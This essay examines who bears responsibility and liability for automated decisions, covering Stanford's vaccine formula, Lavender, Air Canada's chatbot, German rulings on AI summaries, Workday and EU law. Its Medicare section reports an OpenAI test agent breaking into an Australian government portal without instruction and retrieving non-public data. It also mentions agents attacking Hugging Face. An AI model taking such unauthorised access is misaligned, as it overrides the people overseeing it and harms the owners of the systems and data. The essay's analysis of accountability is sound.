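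Leaders at Stanford Medicine, a group of hospitals and clinics in California, blamed an algorithm for how they allocated the first 5,000 doses of a COVID-19 vaccine among staff in December 2020. The list of recipients included only seven of roughly 1,300 residents, the doctors in training who did much of the work with COVID patients. It also included some senior doctors who were working from home.

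When residents protested on 18 December, a Stanford director told them that ethicists and infectious-disease experts had spent weeks on a complex algorithm, which "clearly didn't work right".

Eileen Guo and Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review obtained a description of the algorithm and published it a few days later. It was a points formula that people had written by hand, and it involved no machine learning. Staff earned points under three headings:

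- **Age.** The score rose steadily with age, with extra points for people over 65 or under 25. Most residents were somewhere in between.
- **Job.** Points depended on how common COVID was among people in the same role and department, and on that role's share of the tests taken. Residents moved between departments, so many had no fixed one to enter.
- **State guidance.** Points reflected the California health department's advice on which groups were at the highest risk.

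The formula had no term for how much time a person spent with COVID patients. The software did what its designers specified, and anyone who looked at the resulting list should have seen the problem. According to the residents, leaders learned of it several days before the protest and decided not to change the list.

The Stanford case fits Helen Nissenbaum's description of the computer as a scapegoat better than Robodebt or Horizon does. But the residents did not accept the excuse, and Stanford soon apologised, said that it took "complete responsibility" for the errors and revised its plan. The director may not have meant to make an excuse, since he said "our algorithm" and mentioned the people who had designed it.

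It is also unclear whether the formula made anyone feel less responsible when the list was drawn up. Hospital leaders who choose vaccine recipients by hand can easily favour their friends, and a formula is a sensible way to prevent this. A leader who trusted the formula to be fair might have been less likely to check the names. If so, the problem was misplaced trust, and the algorithm was blamed later, in front of an angry crowd.

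### Lavender

The strongest testimony that automated systems distance decision-makers from the people they affect comes from soldiers, and their military disputes it. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. It relied on accounts of an AI system called Lavender from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza.

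According to the officers, Lavender used surveillance data to give almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. It was trained on data about known militants. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. After staff checked a sample of several hundred and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, the army allowed officers to treat its output almost as an order.

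One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in those roles. He said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Douer and Meyer's formula for the human share of responsibility would give such an officer a score close to zero, because he hardly ever changed the outcome.

The same investigation reported that commanders permitted strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The officers said a second system alerted them when a target had gone home, where many of the strikes took place.

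Another officer said that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and went on, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." This is one of the most direct statements of the third step, but it is ambiguous. He may have meant that the machine relieved him of responsibility for choosing someone to kill, or that he trusted it to be calmer than a grieving soldier, which is an argument for using it.

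The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and said that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because neither the system nor the strike records are public. The two accounts overlap more than they appear to, since officers can treat a database that ranks people as a list of targets, whatever its official purpose, and a rule that requires an independent check does not show how long the check took. But six people cannot represent all the units involved. An officer who took part in strikes that killed families may also find it easier to say that the machine had already decided, and Abraham's readers have no way to assess the officers'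 motives.

If the testimony is accurate, humans still made the most important choices. Somebody accepted a known error rate of about 10%, or around 3,700 mistakes if it applied to all 37,000 people. According to the officers, commanders also chose the score at which a person became a target and the number of civilian deaths they would accept. Those who set the pace and the threshold had far more control than the officer with 20 seconds.

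### The Medicare portal breach

In the newest case, in June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running in internal tests broke into an Australian government website, though nobody had told it to. The agent made no decision about any person, so the case cannot show whether its makers treated affected people differently. The case is useful mainly for how the company and the government talked about responsibility.

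Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. The portal belonged to Services Australia, the department that had run Robodebt under an earlier name. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent got the server to carry out its instructions without a password and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

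OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. It notified Services Australia only on 10 September, by email to an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the message about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. People at both the company and the agencies caused all of these delays.

### What the company and the government said

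OpenAI usually described the breach as something its models did. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the models had taken "actions we did not intend". OpenAI's public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), says that the models accessed government sites "in ways they were not authorised to". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes chief strategy officer Jason Kwon using the phrase "in ways they were not directed to" at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October.

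These statements may well be true, but they are also what a lawyer would want the company to say. Information Age quotes the lawyer Blaine Hattie on a possible offence, unauthorised access to restricted data. An AI agent has no legal personality and cannot intend anything, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed it had the intention or knowledge. Hattie expected this to be very difficult if nobody had directed or foreseen what the agent did. OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked whether it thought it had broken the law.

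OpenAI did not deny that it had to answer for the agent. Kwon began by apologising and said that the breach should not have happened. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Kwon promised faster notification and a review of agents' activity back to November 2025, and supported laws that would make companies report breaches. Kwon also called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". OpenAI's response is close to what Maximilian Kiener recommends, because the company agreed to explain and repair a harm while leaving open whether it was at fault. It was more specific about its fault in responding late than in letting the breach happen.

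Critics blamed OpenAI for the breach. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the company could have prevented it by disconnecting the computer from the internet. Dana McKay of RMIT University objected to calling the model "misaligned", since its developers had programmed it to overcome obstacles. OpenAI said that the model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in its public products (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). This helps explain the breach, but people at the company had decided to use the model without those safeguards.

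The Australian government blamed OpenAI but was less certain about the law. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said, "There will obviously be legal consequences". Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the incident both unacceptable and "relatively minor". After OpenAI apologised, Albanese called the company "constructive and open" and said the dangers of AI were a global problem. According to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026), the government wanted to bring criminal charges if it could but had not yet determined who was legally responsible. The government also wants AI companies to invest in Australia, which may have softened its tone.

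Journalists shifted responsibility to the machine more readily than OpenAI did. The Queenslander's report begins with an agent that "went rogue". After OpenAI's agents attacked the technology company Hugging Face in July, a specialist quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026) had warned that this phrase must not become a way of shifting responsibility from the institutions behind AI systems. In the Medicare case, the phrase did not have that effect in public, since politicians demanded explanations from OpenAI from the start. It was much less clear whether a court could hold anyone to account.

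### How much the cases can prove

Writers choose these cases because they ended badly. An agency that finds a faulty formula in its first week and apologises to a few dozen people will not face a royal commission, so nobody knows how many such cases there are. Even a perfect account of Robodebt could not show how often automation makes officials feel less answerable.

The Windrush scandal, in which British immigration officials relied mostly on rules and forms rather than software, offers a partial comparison. In the 2010s, officials wrongly treated many people as illegal residents even though they had lived in Britain lawfully since arriving from the Caribbean as children. Officials typically demanded documents for every year of residence. Some people lost their jobs or homes, and the government detained or deported others. Wendy Williams, who reviewed the scandal, reported in 2020 that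 officials had lost sight of the people their policies affected. The scandal closely resembles Robodebt, in which people also had to produce old paperwork. If systems with and without software produce the same indifference, the software may not be the main cause.

People's later statements are also poor evidence of what they felt at the time. Kwon was trying to save his company's reputation, Vennells was trying to save her own, and the Stanford director was facing a protest. The Lavender officers' testimony is more persuasive in one respect, because they admitted to conduct that reflects badly on them, though anonymity reduced their risk. The most reliable evidence comes from documents whose writers did not expect outsiders to read them, such as the 2014 legal advice on averaging and Clarke's advice on Horizon.

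Those documents mostly show people who knew about a fault and carried on. Robodebt officials had the legal advice before the scheme started, and the Post Office went on defending Horizon for six years after Clarke's warning. If the residents were right, Stanford's leaders also knew about the mistake in their formula before the protest. These people may have felt little concern for those they harmed, but they still knew who was in charge. Their conduct looks more like concealment, or in Stanford's case a hasty excuse, than like the result of a machine making them feel less responsible.

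Holmes found it remarkable how little interest anyone had shown in whether Robodebt was legal, which suggests an organisation in which nobody felt answerable. The software does not appear to have caused this, because the decision to leave the legal advice out of the Cabinet proposal came before the automated system had sent any letters. Holmes's finding is therefore not good evidence for the third step.

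## Where the law puts liability

Most legal disputes about automated decisions are over which organisation is liable, what the affected person has to prove, and whether a score counts as a decision. Few defendants have openly argued in court that a machine, rather than its owner, was responsible for a harm.

### Air Canada's chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline did not give the discount after the trip. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

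In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal wrote that the airline was in effect treating its chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called this "a remarkable submission" and ruled that the chatbot was part of the website. Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* reports that the tribunal thought Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers could not be expected to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02.

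The words about a separate legal entity were the tribunal's interpretation of the airline's argument, although commentators often cite the case as one of a company blaming its AI. According to the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The airline apparently offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had designed it. The same argument would probably have failed if a human employee had given the wrong answer, so the tribunal did not need new law to reject it. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

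### Google's AI summaries

Google lost a bigger case in Germany. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, the summary that Google shows alongside its links. The overview began by affirming that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It also falsely connected the publisher to companies accused of luring people into subscriptions. The first source it cited did not mention the publisher.

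The publisher and its subsidiary asked for an injunction. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information automatically, so it had to act only after being told of an obvious violation. German courts had treated search engines this way for years, but on 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I (2026) rejected the argument and ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims.

PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. The AI summary had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of its sources. Google had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms. If Google were not liable, the publishers would have had no adequate remedy, because the owners of the other websites had never made the false statements. Google argued that users know they should check AI answers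 against the links. The judges replied that the summary read like a complete answer and carried no warning, and that a summary would be of little use if people had to check every link.

Google argued that other websites' authors were responsible, and did not claim that the AI was. The judges gave the summary's opinions less protection as free speech because an algorithm had produced them and they did not express anyone's convictions. Google therefore had to answer for the statements as its own but could not fully defend them as its own opinions. These two positions are consistent if liability depends on controlling the system and free speech mainly protects people who hold a view.

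The ruling is preliminary, and Google has said it will appeal (Security Management, 2026). *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes German courts as converging on the same position and cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. However, the Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle and dismissed the claim because the summary was not false. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (Grünecker, 2026) reports that on 1 June 2026 a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results because users understand that the text summarises other websites. The Berlin court did not suggest that the AI was responsible, and the different legal claims may explain part of its disagreement with the other courts.

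### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has a similar rule. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to civil lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, these defendants may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the bill's author, Maggy Krell, gave the example of AI that had coaxed children into harming themselves.

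The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow but targeted. The ban removes one defence and creates no new duty, so plaintiffs must still prove negligence or some other legal wrong. Defendants may still present other defences, including evidence that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The state senate clarified these exceptions shortly before the bill passed, according to the legislative analysis *AB 316* (2025).

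The exception for foreseeability leaves room for something like a responsibility gap. Suppose an insurer's AI agent cancels a patient's treatment because of a fault that careful testing had not revealed. The insurer cannot argue in its defense that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the mistake. A jury that believes this might find nobody liable. The insurer and the developer may also blame each other, and the patient could have trouble showing which was at fault.

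### Employers and software vendors

*Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether a vendor can be liable for decisions that its customers make. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants. He sued Workday in 2023, but not the employers. Workday replied that it does not make hiring decisions.

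In 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their hiring decisions to it. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported this theory, and that Lin ruled partly to avoid loopholes in liability. The theory adds Workday as a defendant, but the employers can still be liable for discriminating through a vendor's software.

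In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Lin gave preliminary approval for other older applicants to join the age-discrimination claim. Workday again said that it did not reject anybody. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, Lin answered that a low score could amount to a recommendation not to hire someone. The group might include hundreds of millions of people, but Lin said that widespread discrimination, if it had happened, was no reason not to tell them about the case.

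Workday then argued, HR Dive reported, that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over "disparate impact", which is when a practice disadvantages one group, whether or not anyone intended it to. Lin disagreed. According to Law360's running record of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin also refused in June 2026 to dismiss claims under Californian law, and in July refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question.

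None of these rulings establishes that the software discriminated. Bussing (2026), in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, summed up a March order as "not much, carry on", because a judge at that stage only asks whether the plaintiffs would have a legal claim if their allegations were true. The case has so far shown that a vendor cannot end such a lawsuit early by saying that its customers make the decisions.

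### When a score counts as a decision

A similar defence had already failed under European data-protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. As Mondaq's *Algorithmic Scoring and the CJEU Decision on SHUFA* explains, an organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract makes this necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

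The word "solely" seemed to let companies avoid the rule by dividing the process between them. One company could calculate a score and another could have an employee make the formal decision, so that neither made a fully automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a bank had refused a loan to an applicant, known as OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general explanation and argued that the lender had made the decision.

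On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) gives two reasons for the ruling. First, the German court that referred the case had reported that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant had a poor score. Second, applicants would lose protection if only the bank's step counted as the decision. People have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but the bank did not know how the credit agency SCHUFA calculated its scores, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain.

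Like the judges in Munich, the Court of Justice considered whom the affected person could turn to if it accepted the company's argument. This may be a better way to locate liability than asking who made the decision, because each company in a chain can truthfully say that it did only part of the work.

The judgment also makes a score's legal status depend on how closely the lender follows it. The same score can count as a decision or merely as advice, and the court did not say how much influence makes it a decision. A score clearly counts as one if the bank refuses nearly everyone who scores low, whereas the risk score that Virginia's judges often ignored probably would not. A lender might try to avoid the rule by having staff overrule the score now and then, but a court would have good reason to disregard such rare exceptions because they add little to the human share in Douer and Meyer's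 formula.

Article 22 restricts automated decisions but does not ban them. National Law Review's *CJEU Rules GDPR Prohibition on Automated Decision-Making Applies to Credit Scoring* notes that the Court of Justice left it to the German court to decide whether national law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring. A European government could probably pass a law setting care hours by a formula like the one in Arkansas, if the law included adequate safeguards.

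### The EU's new product liability rules

From 9 December 2026, EU law will treat software, including AI, as a product. Under *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not at fault. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It does not apply to products that were on the market before that date.

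The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that judges can order companies to disclose evidence in an understandable form. Judges can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. Manufacturers can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This leaves a small responsibility gap, which countries may close by removing the defence. Finland has long done so, so a Finnish manufacturer can be liable for a defect that nobody could have found.

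EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to a press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

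The directive may do little for people harmed by an automated decision. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that it covers harm to people but not their financial losses, and gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves any losses caused by its AI agent with the client. According to the directive's introductory text, discrimination and breaches of privacy also do not give rise to liability on their own. Someone wrongly refused a job, a loan or a benefit would therefore usually have no claim under the directive. If it had applied in Arkansas, Tammy Dobbs might have claimed for an injury caused by going without care, but not for the lost hours of care themselves. Her claim would also have been against the software's maker, although the department had made most of the choices.

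A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have been more useful to people like Dobbs. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for cases in which the victim must prove fault, including discrimination claims. Once a victim had shown fault, judges could in some circumstances have presumed that the fault caused what the AI system did. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Nothing has replaced it, so these claims still depend on each country's law.

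Members of the European Parliament argued about reviving it in October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable in the same way as other manufacturers. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member from Sweden, replied that the EU's AI Act is already a full set of rules. But the AI Act mostly regulates how companies build and use AI. As the Munich judges noted, a person harmed by an AI system can use the Act only to complain to a regulator, and must seek compensation elsewhere.

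### Rules that require a human overseer

Lawmakers also try to keep humans responsible by requiring them to supervise automated systems. Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used for hiring, credit and welfare. Makers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, watch for automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

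These duties were to apply from August 2026. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* (2026) reported in the spring that lawmakers and national governments both wanted to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Stanciuc writes that the reform package later delayed a core part of the Act.

A human who approves every output satisfies a simple oversight rule without controlling anything. Ben Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), called this "quasi-automation" after studying self-driving cars, police searches based on airline passenger data, and content moderation at Facebook. Wagner proposed seven criteria for telling it apart from real control. They are listed here with situations that would fail them:

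| Criterion | A situation that would fail it |
|---|---|
| Time for each case | An intelligence officer spends about 20 seconds on each target, as one said of Lavender. |
| Qualifications | People hearing appeals in Idaho say that the formula is beyond their expertise. |
| Liability if something goes wrong | British branch managers have to pay for errors that Horizon made. |
| Support | A moderator reviews traumatic images without any counselling. |
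| How well the operator and system are adapted to each other | A caseworker leaves out an important fact because the form has no field for it. |
| Access to information | An official sees a score but not the records behind it. |
| Authority to change the result | Arkansas nurses cannot move anyone to another tier. |

The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, who could look up the original records and sometimes overruled the software, would do well on most of these criteria. But the criteria only describe working conditions, and an operator with plenty of time and authority may still approve everything. An agency could test for this by occasionally inserting a wrong result and checking whether anyone objects.

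In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 such policies and argues that they do more harm than good. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes, and that by promising a safeguard that does not work, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. When something goes wrong, the operator can then become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they had little control over.

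Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that people can oversee the algorithm as planned. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal. Under this procedure, Arkansas would have had to defend its decision to remove the nurses' discretion before anyone lost care.

The evidence on whether people can oversee algorithms is more mixed than Green's argument suggests. Angelova and colleagues found that bail judges mostly made poor decisions when they overruled the algorithm, but the Allegheny screeners caught some wrong scores. The best argument for human oversight is that software will sometimes be applied to a case its designers never considered, and only a person who knows about the case and has the power to change the result can correct it in time. Without such a person, the affected individual has to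 appeal or sue.

This defence applies only to overseers who have real control. A law that sets out what they need, as the AI Act does, at least gives regulators a standard to enforce. Green's proposal is also compatible with the defence, because an agency that had shown in advance that its overseers could catch mistakes would have good reason to keep those overseers.

### Proving what the software did

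A person can have a good claim against the right defendant and still lose for lack of evidence. Moffatt's case was easy to prove because the chatbot's answer was in writing and the loss was the difference between two fares. A rejected job applicant has to find out how the software scored the application, and the employer may reply that it would have chosen someone else anyway. The company usually holds the relevant records. In England, the presumption that computers work properly made proof even harder for Post Office branch managers.

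The disclosure rules in the Product Liability Directive address this problem, but only for the kinds of harm the Directive covers. In *Mobley*, combining the claims of many applicants may help because, unlike a single rejection, a pattern across thousands can show that the software disadvantaged a group, even if it doesn't show why the software rejected any particular member.

### Who ends up paying

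The organisation that loses in court may not bear the cost. A contract can require the vendor to reimburse the deployer for damages, or the reverse, and either can buy insurance. Reed Smith advises companies to review these arrangements before the new directive applies. The directive forbids contracts that reduce what an injured person can claim, but companies may still agree among themselves who pays.

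A contract in which a vendor promises to cover all of an agency's losses does not hurt a victim who gets paid in full, and it can put the cost on the company best able to prevent the harm. But it can also give the agency less reason to check the software, and the vendor may never meet the people the software affects.

### Liability that no individual feels

Legal liability might restore people's sense of responsibility if it made them expect to answer for what a system does. The cockpit experiments give some support for this, since accountability reduced automation bias, but the students were held accountable personally. In most of the cases here, the organisation is liable and its staff lose nothing. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, which is very unlikely to have affected anyone who chose the chatbot, and Australian taxpayers funded the Robodebt settlements.

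Vetrugno expects rulings like the one in Munich to extend to company directors, who will have to show that they governed their AI systems even if they did not understand every output. That could make directors feel more responsible. It could also lead them to commission more paperwork to prove they followed a procedure. Nobody appears to have tested whether making an organisation liable changes how responsible its employees feel towards the people affected.

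The Munich order does threaten individuals. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and if it does not pay, members of its management could go to jail, according to the official German text, LG München I (2026). This provision is standard in German injunctions, and a company as rich as Google is unlikely to leave a fine unpaid.

Making operators personally liable would be a more direct way to make someone feel responsible, but that person would often be the wrong one. An Arkansas nurse who could be sued over every cut would have worried a great deal, but still could not have changed anyone's hours.
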